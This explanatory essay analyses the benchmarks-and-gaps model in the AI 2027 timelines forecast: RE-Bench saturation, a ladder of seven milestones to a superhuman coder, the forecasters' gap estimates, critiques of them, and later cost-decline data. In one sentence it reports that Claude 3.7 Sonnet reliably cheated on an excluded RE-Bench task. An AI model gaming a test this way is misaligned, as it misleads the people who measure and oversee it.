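# The gaps between RE-Bench saturation and a superhuman coder in the AI 2027 timelines forecast

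## What the forecast measures and why it needs gaps

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario of AI development over the next few years. In the scenario, a leading company has an AI by 2027 that can do all of its programming, and AI research speeds up from there. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, estimates when such an AI will actually arrive. Eli Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project. Nikola Jurkovic was at Harvard and a part-time intern at METR, which tests what AI systems can do. The forecasting firm FutureSearch was also a co-author and contributed its own numbers.

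The AI 2027 timelines forecast calls this AI a superhuman coder (SC) and predicts when the leading company will have it internally, which may be months before any customer does. The forecast assumes that no pandemic, nuclear war or similar catastrophe occurs, that neither governments nor companies deliberately slow the work, and that supply chains are not disrupted.

The AI 2027 timelines forecast uses two models. One extends METR's trend in the length of tasks that AIs can complete until it reaches the length required for a superhuman coder. Lifland thought that an AI able to do six-month tasks from real work fairly consistently could automate large coding projects. But METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and the people METR timed were less expert and less familiar with the code than a company's best engineers. So he set the bar on METR's scale at ten years, a single number that has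 to account for nearly every way in which the tests are too easy. His 80% interval (the range he thinks has an 80% chance of containing the true value) runs from one month to 1,200 years.

The other model, benchmarks-and-gaps, estimates when AI will reach a very high score on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, and then adds the time needed to cross each listed gap between that test and a superhuman coder. Lifland puts significantly more weight on this model because it models the gaps explicitly. In April 2025, its median dates for a superhuman coder were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

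### The superhuman coder

Suppose a company uses 5% of its computing power to run an AI. The AI is a superhuman coder if that is enough to run 30 times as many copies as the company has human research engineers, and if each copy finishes coding tasks, on average, 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. An AI that writes code 30 times faster but needs many more attempts would fall short. Lifland and Jurkovic expect companies to be using roughly 5% of their computing power this way by the time a superhuman coder exists.

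For a company with 100 research engineers, the definition requires 3,000 copies, each as productive as 30 of the company's best engineers. If the work divided perfectly, the copies would together be as productive as 90,000 such engineers.

The job covers all the coding in AI research, in every field where any of the company's researchers is an expert. It includes implementing experiments, but not thinking of them or deciding which to run first. Lifland and Jurkovic expect the first superhuman coder to have at least the "research taste" of a median researcher at a leading company, but they don't require it.

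### RE-Bench and saturation

The test is RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks from METR, each meant to take a human expert about eight hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes them. In one, the engineer gets a script that fine-tunes a language model and has to make it run faster without changing what it does. In others, the engineer has to write a fast program for a graphics chip, repair a model whose word embeddings are in the wrong order, turn the old model GPT-2 into a decent chatbot, or build prompts and tooling that help GPT-3.5 solve programming-contest problems.

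Lifland and Jurkovic use only these five. They dropped a task about predicting the best settings for a larger model, because an AI with many tries can succeed at it by luck. They also dropped one that forbids certain programming operations, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the top scorer at the time, reliably cheated on it.

A program scores each attempt on a continuous scale, where the code supplied at the start earns 0 and an expert's reference solution earns 1. The median human score is 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. In early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 0.6 with Best-of-K, which keeps the best-scoring of K attempts.

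"Saturation" in this forecast means an average RE-Bench score of 1.5. Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues, who introduced RE-Bench in a 2024 paper, estimated a ceiling for each task, and the midpoints of those estimates average 1.67. Lifland and Jurkovic lowered the threshold to 1.5 to make sure it was reachable. That score beats roughly 95% of human attempts, and they judge it to be about what the best human would average. Individual scores vary with luck and the choice of task, so averaging 1.5 is harder than reaching it once. The AI must not cost more than a human would for the same work. Lifland and Jurkovic allow best-of-K because, they argue, the human experts could check their scores too.

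The level is demanding in another way. Four of the seven ceiling midpoints lie below 1.5 and two are around 2.3, so the average depends heavily on the tasks with the most headroom. (On METR's easier pass/fail scoring, Claude Opus 4.6 has since averaged about 97%, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page.)

### What a saturated benchmark leaves out

Lifland and Jurkovic didn't think an AI that matched the best human on RE-Bench would be close to a superhuman coder. They expected it to need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks, though it would sometimes manage hours of work with little help. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, by FutureSearch's Dan Schwarz, describes the same starting point as an AI that does well on realistic tasks in a controlled environment, each requiring about 500 lines of code and eight hours of skilled human work.

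Eight hours is short compared with projects that take an engineer months. The codebases are also small, with a typical solution changing about 250 lines in files that total about 500. A program grades all the work. Kwa and colleagues point out that this limits how open-ended a task can be and reduces the need for sensible judgment. METR's tasks also involve no other agents, and their environment rarely changes unless the AI changes it.

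How long a coding task takes depends heavily on whether the person knows the code. Kwa and colleagues gave a few real issues from one of their own code repositories to both its maintainers and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and one fix that took a maintainer 5 minutes took a contractor 81. The AI models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that an "eight-hour" AI can do what a capable newcomer does in eight hours, and AI companies don't give their hardest projects to newcomers.

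Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved over time at a similar rate on the more and less messy tasks. This gives some support for treating the gaps as delays measured in months, though it can't show that the same holds for work far messier than anything METR tested.

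Wijk and colleagues named four main categories of difference between RE-Bench and real AI research: time horizon, engineering complexity, feedback loops and parallel projects. Lifland and Jurkovic added one for specialization, one for cost and speed, and one for any differences not yet identified.

### The ladder of milestones

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI needs six months to learn to handle huge codebases and six months to learn to work from vague instructions. Companies would pursue both at once, and some of the same skills serve both, so the total could be anything from six months to twelve. Lifland and Jurkovic avoid this problem by putting the gaps in a fixed order. Each gap ends at a milestone, and each milestone keeps all the earlier demands and adds one:

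1. **Time horizon.** The AI completes a wide variety of AI research software projects that take people about a month. It succeeds 80% of the time, at human cost and speed. It changes up to 10,000 lines, in files of up to 20,000 lines in total, and it gets clear instructions and automatic tests.
2. **Engineering complexity.** It now changes more than 20,000 lines, in files that can total over 500,000.
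3. **Feedback loops.** Nobody supplies tests any more, and the instructions shrink to a vague description of the goal.
4. **Parallel projects.** The work spans several codebases that have to fit together, such as a training pipeline and the pipeline that analyses its results.
5. **Specialization.** The projects are the very ones that AI companies are working on.
6. **Cost and speed.** There are 30 times as many copies as engineers, each 30 times faster.
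7. **Other gaps.** The AI is a superhuman coder.

Each milestone is strictly harder than the one before, so an AI has to pass them in order, and the time between two of them can't be negative. The forecaster estimates only the time remaining after the previous milestone, so the estimates can be added together. Only the required task length may keep growing along the way, and the authors guess that it reaches about six months by the end.

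The size of a gap therefore depends on its place in the order. If feedback loops came first, the estimate for that gap would have to include skills that the present order assigns to earlier steps. Each estimate is also about a system that nobody has seen. The milestones are measurable in principle, but no existing benchmark could show whether an AI has passed one, and the forecast predicts that all the relevant current benchmarks will be saturated by then.

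The forecast's unit is the 2024-month, the amount of AI progress made in one month at the pace of 2024. If progress runs twice as fast as in 2024, a gap of six 2024-months takes three calendar months. This lets the forecasters estimate how hard a gap is to close without guessing how much AI will be speeding up research by the time companies reach it.

The model uses a lognormal distribution for every gap except the time-horizon step, so the logarithm of each gap's size follows a bell curve. A lognormal quantity is always positive and has a long upper tail. Its median is the geometric mean of the two ends of the 80% interval. Lifland's interval for engineering complexity is 0.5 to 18 months, so the median is √(0.5 × 18) = 3 months. The mean is about 8 months because the small chance of a very long delay raises it.

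The estimates, as medians with 80% intervals in 2024-months, are these:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 18 [2, 144] | 16 [1, 125] | 12.7 [1.7, 48] |
| Engineering complexity | 3 [0.5, 18] | 3 [0.5, 18] | 11 [2.4, 33.9] |
| Feedback loops | 6 [0.8, 45] | 3 [0.5, 18] | 18.3 [1.7, 58] |
| Parallel projects | 1.4 [0.5, 4] | 1.2 [0.5, 3] | 2 [0.7, 5.3] |
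| Specialization | 1.7 [0.5, 6] | 0.4 [0.1, 2] | 2.4 [0.5, 4.7] |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 [1, 48] | 6 [1, 36] | 13.5 [4.5, 36] |
| Other gaps | 5.5 [1, 30] | 3 [0.5, 18] | 14.7 [2, 58.8] |

Lifland and Jurkovic say they had better data for time horizon and for cost and speed, and estimated the other gaps "much less rigorously". FutureSearch's column combines two forecasters' estimates, and its medians don't follow the lognormal rule. For feedback loops, the interval runs from 1.7 to 58, which has a geometric mean of 9.9, about half the stated median of 18.3. A simulation that fitted a lognormal to that interval would use a much smaller median gap than the table's.

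Adding medians shows where the forecasters differ, though the totals are only rough because the distributions are so skewed. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the physicist and blogger titotal counts 18 months for Lifland's time-horizon step and 24.5 for everything after it. The figures are 16 and 16.6 months for Jurkovic, and 12.7 and 61.9 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch therefore has the shortest time-horizon step of the three, and all of its extra time comes from the later gaps.

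### The time-horizon step

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. To measure it, Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on most of a set of 170 tasks, estimated the times for the rest, and ran AI models on the same set. For each model they then fitted a curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes people, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizons are four to six times shorter. Lifland and Jurkovic use the 80% horizon, which was 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In this model they also measure task length by how long top experts take, whereas METR used the times of its paid testers. They made this difference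 explicit only in December 2025.

At saturation, the AI matches what the best human achieves in eight hours. Lifland guesses that this amounts to 60% reliability on eight-hour tasks. The figure is above 50% because an AI's skills are uneven and RE-Bench leaves less room above a score of 1.5 than below it, so the AI has to beat the human on more than half the tasks to match the human's average score. He estimates that raising the required reliability from 60% to 80% shortens the horizon by a factor of about 3.5, which leads him to a median of roughly 2.5 hours. METR's curve, on which the horizon drops fivefold between 50% and 80% reliability, supports his estimate, giving a factor of 3.1 and a horizon of 2.6 hours.

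The target task length is less settled. The milestone is about a month, or 160 working hours, but the simulation uses an interval from 8 to 1,000 hours, whose median is 89 hours, a little over two working weeks. (Elsewhere on the page the lower end is 4 hours, which would make the median 63.) The milestone's line counts don't quite follow either. The forecast scales code size in proportion to task length, and a month is 20 times RE-Bench's eight hours. Multiplying RE-Bench's 250 changed lines and 500 lines of files by 20 gives 5,000 and 10,000, each half the milestone's figure.

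The AI 2027 timelines forecast uses METR's data to estimate that the horizon's doubling time was about 4.5 months in March 2025. For the period after saturation, it uses an interval of 0.5 to 18 months, with a median of 3. The forecast shortens the doubling time partly because the trend may be accelerating, and partly because METR's trend would overshoot the milestone, since an AI that could do month-long METR tasks could probably cope with worse feedback than the milestone requires.

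Going from 2.5 hours to 80 hours, or two working weeks, is a 32-fold increase. That is five doublings, which take 15 months at 3 months each. Reaching a full month of work takes one more doubling, for a total of 18 months. Lifland's simulation, which draws every input at random and lets the doublings speed up or slow down, has a median of 18 months, and Jurkovic's has a median of 16.

titotal objects that the forecasters are guessing a horizon and a doubling time for some future moment, when they could have started from METR's measurements of the present. He adds that the shorter doubling time allows for an accelerating trend even in the simulation runs that assume no acceleration. The second complaint is right as far as it goes, though it doesn't touch the argument about overshooting. If the doubling time had stayed at 4.5 months, five doublings would take 22.5 months, so at most seven or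 eight months hang on it. The width of the guess matters more. At one end of the authors' own interval for the doubling time, five doublings take two and a half months, and at the other they take seven and a half years.

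## Engineering complexity and feedback loops

FutureSearch's medians for the gaps after the time-horizon step add up to 37 months more than Lifland's. The engineering complexity and feedback loops gaps account for 20 of those months. Nobody had direct data on either gap. Lifland and Jurkovic extrapolated from METR's tasks, which have small codebases and automatic scoring, and FutureSearch didn't trust the extrapolation.

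### From 20,000 lines to 500,000

The engineering-complexity milestone doubles the amount of code that the AI has to change, from 10,000 lines to 20,000, and makes the files around it 25 times larger. (Lifland and Jurkovic give the increase in changed lines as 1x in one place and 2x in another, but only 2x fits their milestones.)

Lifland guesses that the number of changed lines affects difficulty more than file size does, especially for large changes, and treats the two increases as equivalent to a fourfold increase overall. On METR's tasks, both line counts grow roughly in proportion to the time a task takes, so he assumes AI takes about as long to double the amount of code it can handle as to double its time horizon. At 3 months per doubling, a fourfold increase takes 6 months. He halves that to 3 because code size should double faster when nothing else about the task is getting harder.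 A factor of 6 in each direction gives his interval of 0.5 to 18 months. Jurkovic adopts both the estimate and the reasoning.

No data support the halving or the fourfold figure. On a logarithmic scale, a fourfold increase implies a weight of about 73% on changed lines and 27% on file size. With equal weights, the increase would be sevenfold and the gap a little over 4 months. With all the weight on file size, the gap would be 7 months, so the choice of weights alone can't produce FutureSearch's estimate of 11 months.

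A bigger worry is that METR's tasks don't vary much in how much existing code there is relative to the change required. Their files total only about twice as many lines as the solution changes, because, as Lifland and Jurkovic note, METR favoured tasks that need little background. At the milestone the ratio is 25 to 1, with 20,000 lines to change in a codebase of 500,000. An AI could get steadily better at writing long programs without getting better at finding which lines to change in an unfamiliar codebase, and METR's trend would look much the same.

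FutureSearch's median of 11 months rests largely on this point. Schwarz argues that large changes to large codebases differ in kind from small ones, so a trend fitted to small changes deserves little confidence. Models may also need a new kind of training to make large changes, using examples of good 20,000-line changes to 500,000-line codebases. Companies might have to generate these examples artificially, and FutureSearch allowed for a significant delay in getting that to work. Its forecasters also doubt that skill at writing a new program carries over to repairing an old one, where the job may be to find and change 1% of the lines.

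FutureSearch's notes seem to respond to an earlier draft. They mention a requirement of 100,000 lines, ten times the previous milestone, and an estimate of 4 months, neither of which matches the published forecast. The final milestone is five times larger than the one in the notes, so by FutureSearch's reasoning 11 months may be too short, although its forecasters considered that an AI might have to understand a million lines.

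titotal has a different objection, which is that Lifland's 3-month doubling time contradicts his own simulation. The simulation already starts from 3 months at saturation, and in the runs where growth accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. titotal counts eight more doublings before the engineering gap begins, which would bring the doubling time down to about 1.2 months.

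The contradiction is real, but eight doublings is too many. Eight doublings from the starting horizon of 2.5 hours give 640 hours, which is close to a month of clock time (720 hours). The forecast's month is 160 working hours, which takes only six doublings to reach. The next two doublings take 1.6 and 1.4 months, for a total of 3 months instead of Lifland's 6. Halving that total, as Lifland does, gives a gap of 1.5 months.

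Consistency would therefore shorten this gap, but only in the runs where the doublings speed up, to which Lifland gives a 45% chance. In another 45% of runs, the doubling time stays constant. In the remaining 10%, the doublings slow down and the gap is about 5.6 months. The weighted average is 2.6 months, compared with Lifland's 3 months.

### Whether large projects need different skills

Lifland also has an intuition that much larger codebases won't be difficult for an AI that can already handle month-long projects. Steve Newman, a software engineer who helped write the program that became Google Docs, argues against this kind of reasoning in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*. An engineer who finishes one piece of a big project learns more about the code and the problem, and twenty such small lessons can add up to a reason to rethink the whole approach. Those lessons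 are lost if separate agents do the pieces and then forget everything.

Newman's evidence comes from two of his own projects. Writely, which became Google Docs, took three people four months, or about one person-year. They could keep the whole system in their heads, and they fixed problems as they came up. Scalyr, a system for analysing log data, took ten years and a team that grew to dozens of engineers, or roughly 100 person-years. It ran on thousands of servers, so nobody could keep up by fixing faults one at a time. Engineers had to notice a pattern in a month of faults and find one safe change that would remove that whole category of fault. Newman thinks the skills that were enough for Writely would have been hopelessly inadequate for Scalyr, and often a hindrance.

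This supports FutureSearch's view that size can change the nature of the work. But the milestones are much easier than building Scalyr, and even the six-month tasks that the authors expect by the end would take less work than Writely did. Some of the hard work at Scalyr, such as choosing a new direction after the largest customer left, also wasn't coding, and the definition of a superhuman coder leaves people to decide what to pursue. Newman's point is stronger when applied to the codebase, because a month's work inside a 500,000-line system may well require the kind of knowledge that his veterans had built up over years.

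He would set the bar for fully automated software engineering at projects of 100 person-years. In late 2025, AIs completed two-hour tasks half the time. He counts about 16 doublings from there to his bar, which would take until around the beginning of 2035 at METR's long-run pace of seven months per doubling. Lifland's bar is six months of work, so his is 200 times higher, or between seven and eight more doublings. The extra doublings would add almost two years at Lifland's pace of three months each, and about four and a half years at seven months each.

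A reader of Newman's essay who does research on language models replied that the average project in that field takes 3 to 4 months and that even major ones rarely take more than nine. The reader thought this made AI research unusually easy to automate compared with software engineering in general. The length of AI research projects looks like the better measure for a forecast about coding inside AI companies, though researchers may run these short projects on systems that are much older and larger.

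### Working without a score

At the feedback-loops milestone, the AI has to work without the tests and clear instructions. Without tests, it can't use best-of-K, because an AI that makes twenty attempts needs some way of telling which is best. It also can't constantly check its work during a single attempt. FutureSearch's forecasters point out that the AI agents in the RE-Bench paper called the scoring program 25.3 or 36.8 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for the human experts. Much of the agents' success came from adjusting the initial settings and seeing how the score changed.

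Lifland has intuitions on both sides. An AI that can do long, difficult projects with feedback has probably practised many of the skills that vaguer work requires. On the other hand, progress on easily checked benchmarks has repeatedly surprised him, while the practical effects have been smaller than he expected. He gets his number by multiplying three guesses:

| Factor | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
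| Months of progress lost without best-of-K | 1 to 18 | 4.2 |
| Scale-up, because losing best-of-K is only 5–50% of the way to very hard-to-check work | 2 to 20 | 6.3 |
| Share of the gap that earlier milestones haven't already closed | 10% to 50% | 22% |
| Product | 0.8 to 45 | 6.0 |

If the three ranges are independent lognormals, their product has a median of 6 months and an 80% interval of 0.8 to 45 months, exactly as published. Multiplying all the low ends and all the high ends would give 0.2 to 180 months, but three independent guesses are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction. Lifland, who had OpenAI's o3-mini calculate the product, wrote "multiply by 2 to 10" for the second factor. The 10 must be a slip, because 5% of the way implies a multiplier of 20, and only 20 reproduces his result. With 10, the median would be 4.2 months and the interval 0.7 to 27 months.

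At the middle values, losing all feedback would add 27 months, and the earlier milestones have already covered 78% of that. This discount is the weakest part of the estimate. Lifland justifies it on the grounds that massive coding projects already involve a lot of poor feedback. But every milestone up to this point comes with clear instructions and tests, so an AI could have passed them by relying on the feedback that this step removes. Lifland himself raises the possibility that AIs may keep improving on checkable tasks largely by trying many things and seeing what works. If the earlier milestones had closed half of the gap, 13 months would remain, and if they had closed a third, 18 months would remain, which is FutureSearch's figure.

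Jurkovic estimates from RE-Bench scores that best-of-K equals 4 to 8 months of progress on the benchmark and accounts for about a third of the feedback gap, so the whole gap is 12 to 24 months. He expects AIs that can handle long projects in huge codebases to have already closed half of it, which leaves 6 to 12 months.

Jurkovic also looks at how far AI lags on METR's messier tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the messier ones in February 2025, 15 months after a version of GPT-4 had passed that level on the tidier ones. On tasks longer than an hour, OpenAI's o1 succeeded on about 10% of the messier ones in December 2024, 7 months after GPT-4o had passed that level on the tidier ones. He considers the longer tasks more representative.

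Yet Jurkovic's final median is 3 months, below all of these figures. His interval of 0.5 to 18 months contains them, and he set the low end partly because training on easily checked tasks might generalize well. But lowering the bottom of a lognormal's interval also lowers its median. With the same top, a median of 7 months would require a bottom of 2.7 months. He calls his estimate mostly an intuitive guess, and the evidence he cites fits Lifland's 6 months, or slightly longer, better than 3 months.

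FutureSearch's median for this gap is 18.3 months, and Schwarz calls the gap FutureSearch's "biggest crux" with the other forecasters. AI systems learn from human raters, from models that imitate human raters, or from automatic checks such as unit tests. If a project takes people six months, and they also need six months to produce a training example or verify an AI's attempt, Schwarz finds it hard to imagine a company building an AI for such projects in much less than six months.

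Six months is only a rough lower limit. Many people could produce or check examples at once, and companies can learn from projects they have already finished, so six months is the length of one round of training data. Still, faster AI-driven research wouldn't shorten this kind of wait unless AIs also took over the checking, whereas in the model it can shorten every gap.

FutureSearch's forecasters add that an AI without clear feedback has to work out what dozens of colleagues want, even though their preferences are partly unstated and keep changing. They say this requires memory and an understanding of the organization's goals. They are more optimistic about planning, which they expect AIs to have learned by the time they reach the earlier milestones. If AIs still can't plan well by then, the forecasters think planning could be the main bottleneck.

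### Progress on what nobody measures

Lifland and Jurkovic's estimates for both gaps rely on how fast AI has been improving at METR's tasks. There is a general reason to think this speed is too high. An early sketch of the benchmarks-and-gaps argument appeared on the forum LessWrong before AI 2027 came out, and a critic replied to it there.

The critic argued that AI companies train their models towards whatever they can measure. This improves benchmark scores most, and probably helps with other easily measured tasks more than with everything else. The skills that companies can't measure remain as gaps. The gaps are therefore a biased sample of skills, and a forecaster who assumes they will close at the pace of benchmarks will expect them to close too soon. Improving an ability is also slower when nobody can quickly tell whether a change has helped.

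In the critic's experience, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have beaten the critic in a coding competition but couldn't do the critic's job for even an hour without constant help. The critic found it hard to say what the model lacked, and suspected that anything easier to describe would already have been a benchmark. Another participant replied that companies might be right to leave such abilities for later. If coding time limits their research, tools that need supervision already speed it up, and the companies can work on the skills that are harder to define once they are moving faster.

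The criticism applies much more to feedback loops than to engineering complexity. Codebase size is easy to measure, and a company can write tests for a large codebase, though at greater expense, so large codebases could become an ordinary training target. Work without tests is harder to turn into a training target because the feedback-loop milestone is defined by the lack of a ready-made check. METR found that models improved about as fast on its messier tasks as on its tidier ones, which counts against the strongest version of the argument. But a program also scores the messier tasks, so they are still measurable.

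Randaly (2025), in *Comments on "AI 2027"*, suggests that some important tasks and knowledge may be impossible to capture in any benchmark, even a messy one. Randaly borrows the term "legibility" from James C. Scott, who used it to describe how institutions make things understandable to outsiders through standard categories and uniform measurements. On this view, AIs that learn from text and are graded by objective tests will struggle with illegible work, such as judgments that depend heavily on context.

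Randaly concludes that the forecast considerably underestimates the feedback gap, and objects that it treats the loss of best-of-K as half of the difficulty. Half is the top of Lifland's range, and Jurkovic's figure is a third. With Lifland's other factors at their middle values, half would give a gap of only 1.9 months, while the bottom of his range, 5%, would give 19 months. His interval therefore includes a much harder problem than his median implies. It doesn't cover the case where skill at checkable work never turns into skill at uncheckable work, because his estimate is scaled up from the loss of best-of-K, which in that case wouldn't be a fixed fraction of the difficulty.

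## Parallel projects, specialization, cost and speed, and the unknown

The last four rows of the table add up to 15.5 months for Lifland, 10.6 for Jurkovic and 32.6 for FutureSearch. The cost and speed row and the allowance for unlisted difficulties make up at least 80% of each total. The forecasters expect parallel projects and specialization to take very little time.

### Two small gaps

The parallel-projects milestone requires the AI to handle several interdependent codebases. The median estimates are 1.4 months for Lifland, 1.2 for Jurkovic and 2 for FutureSearch. Lifland argues that an AI that can do very long research tasks and change files totalling 100,000 lines already has most of the skills it needs. The published engineering milestone is 500,000 lines, so this reason may also date from an earlier draft. Jurkovic gives no reason. FutureSearch's forecasters think practice with complex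 codebases makes the step "plausibly very easy", and that learning to work without tests helps when projects interact in complicated ways.

At the specialization milestone, the projects are the ones AI companies are actually pursuing. Lifland estimates 1.7 months, and his only reason is that the step feels a little harder than parallel projects. Jurkovic argues in more detail for 0.4 months, or about 12 days. He thinks companies can already fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrow set of examples) for their internal tasks without much trouble, and that the model's general ability is what limits the result. He also doesn't expect the tasks AIs do best to differ much from real research engineering, and thinks AIs will probably be at their best on AI research. FutureSearch estimates 2.4 months, again on the grounds that most of the necessary work will have been done in reaching the earlier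 milestones.

Both gaps are small largely because they come late in the sequence. Lifland expects an AI that has closed the earlier gaps to have little left to learn, so the median of 1.4 months doesn't imply that coordinating several codebases is easy.

METR's contractors were slow on code they didn't know, which suggests that specialization could be harder than this. Much of what a company's engineers know is about their own code. In setting the bar for the forecast's other model, Lifland argues that familiarity matters less on long tasks because there is time to pick it up. That seems fair for a month-long project, provided the AI retains what it learns. Even if both of Lifland's medians were three times too small, his total would grow by only about six months.

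### From price declines to seven months

Up to this point, the AI has worked at human cost and speed. For it to qualify as a superhuman coder, the company must also be able to run 30 copies for every research engineer, each 30 times faster than a human, on 5% of its compute.

Lifland estimates this gap from falling prices. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, measured how fast the price of matching an older model's score had fallen on six benchmarks. It used prices per token, the word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year, and the rates across all the benchmarks ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. Lifland uses the median, 50-fold per year, and notes that it rises to 200-fold for trends that start in January 2024. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were also the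 most recent and might not last.

He thinks these rates could be too slow for his purpose. Per-token prices don't count the savings when a model needs fewer tokens for the same task. Epoch AI's trends also start below human cost, and he expects prices to fall faster at the expensive end, because no amount of spending on GPT-2 would have matched the abilities of 2025 models. METR (2026) makes the similar point that the spending needed to reach a fixed score is finite only if the model can reach that score at all.

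RE-Bench results seemed to confirm this. The cost of a given result fell about tenfold between two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released four months apart, which is equivalent to a 1,000-fold fall per year. Lifland discounts this figure because newer data showed that the jump between those versions was unusually large, and because later AIs will waste less computation than best-of-K does, which leaves less to save. He settles on a 10-fold to 10,000-fold fall per year, so a 30-fold fall would take between 0.35 and 1.5 years. The fast end of his range is odd because it is ten times the RE-Bench figure he had just discounted.

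Lifland next considers speed. If an AI costs the same per second as before but finishes a task for a thirtieth of the money, it must have finished 30 times sooner. The two versions of Claude fit that pattern, with equal prices per token and similar speeds. With Epoch AI's cheaper models, however, a 300-fold fall in cost came with only about a 3.5-fold gain in speed, so a 30-fold fall would bring about a twofold gain. Lifland expects the future to look more like the Claude case, but he widens his range to 0.2–3 years to allow for the other possibility, and then to 0.1–4 years "for good measure".

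That last widening of the range lowered the median from 9.3 months to 7.6, because he halved the bottom of the range while raising the top by only a third. Rounding the bottom from 1.2 months to 1 then lowered the median to the published 6.9 months, with an interval of 1 to 48 months.

Jurkovic agrees with most of this but uses slower trends. GPT-4o mini scored about as well as GPT-4 and came out roughly 18 months later, at a hundredth of the output price and an even smaller fraction of the input price. He reads this as a tenfold fall per year, although a hundredfold fall in 18 months is about 22-fold a year. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, matched the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet after half a year at about a third of the cost, which is roughly tenfold a year. He also guesses that the first AIs with a superhuman coder's abilities will need a 10- to 100-fold price cut to cost less than an engineer.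 At tenfold a year, that takes one to two years, yet his median is 6 months. He allows that companies may never let running costs get that high. Since the ladder's milestones require human cost from the time-horizon milestone onwards, the time needed to get down to that cost belongs in the earlier rows.

FutureSearch's median is 13.5 months. Its most aggressive estimate is 10.5 months, which assumes that only the 30-fold price fall matters and that prices drop 50-fold a year. Its most cautious estimate multiplies the two requirements into a 900-fold fall, which takes about three years at tenfold a year, but the forecasters considered that too conservative. Schwarz later wrote that FutureSearch expects token costs to fall about tenfold a year. At that rate even the 30-fold fall takes nearly 18 months, so FutureSearch's median is also shorter than its own expected trend implies.

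### The December 2025 correction

The 900-fold figure was more accurate than Lifland's 30-fold figure. Thirty copies that each work 30 times faster complete 900 times as many tasks, so if the budget stays the same, each task has to become 900 times cheaper. Lifland counted a single 30-fold saving towards both requirements. An AI that needs a thirtieth of the tokens finishes 30 times sooner, but it costs as much per hour as before, so the same budget pays for no more copies.

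In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a note to the forecast that acknowledges the mistake and redoes the calculation in terms of speed and copies. They assume that speed is worth its square in parallel labour, so that one engineer working 30 times faster equals 900 engineers working at normal speed. Extra people are a poor substitute for speed when one step of a project has to wait for another. The requirement then becomes

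30 × 30² = 27,000

units of parallel labour for each engineer. The two trends reach it at different times:

| Trend | Gain in copies | Gain in speed | Gain in parallel labour | Time to 27,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | none | 10× in 4 months | 100× in 4 months | 0.74 years |
| Epoch AI | 15× in 9 months | 2× in 9 months | 60× in 9 months | 1.87 years |

In the Epoch AI row, tokens become 30 times cheaper, but each copy produces them twice as fast, so the same budget pays for only 15 times as many copies.

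Both results are longer than the published median of 0.58 years, and the one based on Epoch AI is more than three times as long. Their geometric mean is 14 months, almost exactly FutureSearch's figure. Even the shorter result, 0.74 years, is probably too short, because it extrapolates from a jump between the two Claude versions that Lifland thought was unusual.

On the RE-Bench trend, after 0.74 years there would be one copy per engineer, working 164 times faster than a person. On Epoch AI's trend, after 1.87 years there would be about 850 copies per engineer, each working 5.6 times faster than a person. The calculation treats both workforces as equivalent to the definition's 30 copies at 30 times the speed. Lifland expects such AIs to be able to turn extra copies into speed by splitting up their tasks, but under the squared term, doubling the speed takes four times as many copies.

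### What has happened to prices since

Later data suggest slower cost declines than Lifland used. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. The same article calls Epoch AI's earlier price data less than ideal because they leave out reasoning models, which reason at length before they answer, and because companies may have tuned cheap models to the benchmarks.

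Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a similar range in *The Price of Progress*. For April 2024 to November 2025, they multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest market price at the time. Among the models with the best scores for the money, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year on science questions and competition mathematics. Their estimate for software engineering was similar but rested on only 21 data points. They attribute the difference from Epoch AI's first figures partly to having counted tokens, since a reasoning model can be cheap per token but expensive per answer.

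At these rates, a 900-fold fall takes 3 to 4.2 years. Two findings suggest that costs would fall faster for a superhuman coder. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest band of scores on the science questions fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. This fits Lifland's argument that an ability gets cheaper fastest when it is new. At 31-fold a year, a 900-fold fall would take two years. A blogger's analysis of two coding benchmarks, which are closer to a superhuman coder's work, found that costs had halved about every two months up to August 2025. At that rate, costs fall about 64-fold a year, and a 900-fold fall would take 1.6 years.

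Using fewer tokens also makes the AI faster, so it is worth more than the drop in cost suggests. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Scoring about 27% took 43 million tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December, but the cost fell only threefold because the newer model's tokens are more expensive. If both models generate tokens at the same speed, the newer one is 8.6 times faster at a third of the cost. By the corrected method, that is a 26-fold gain in parallel labour in eight months. At that rate, the gain would reach 27,000-fold in about two years.

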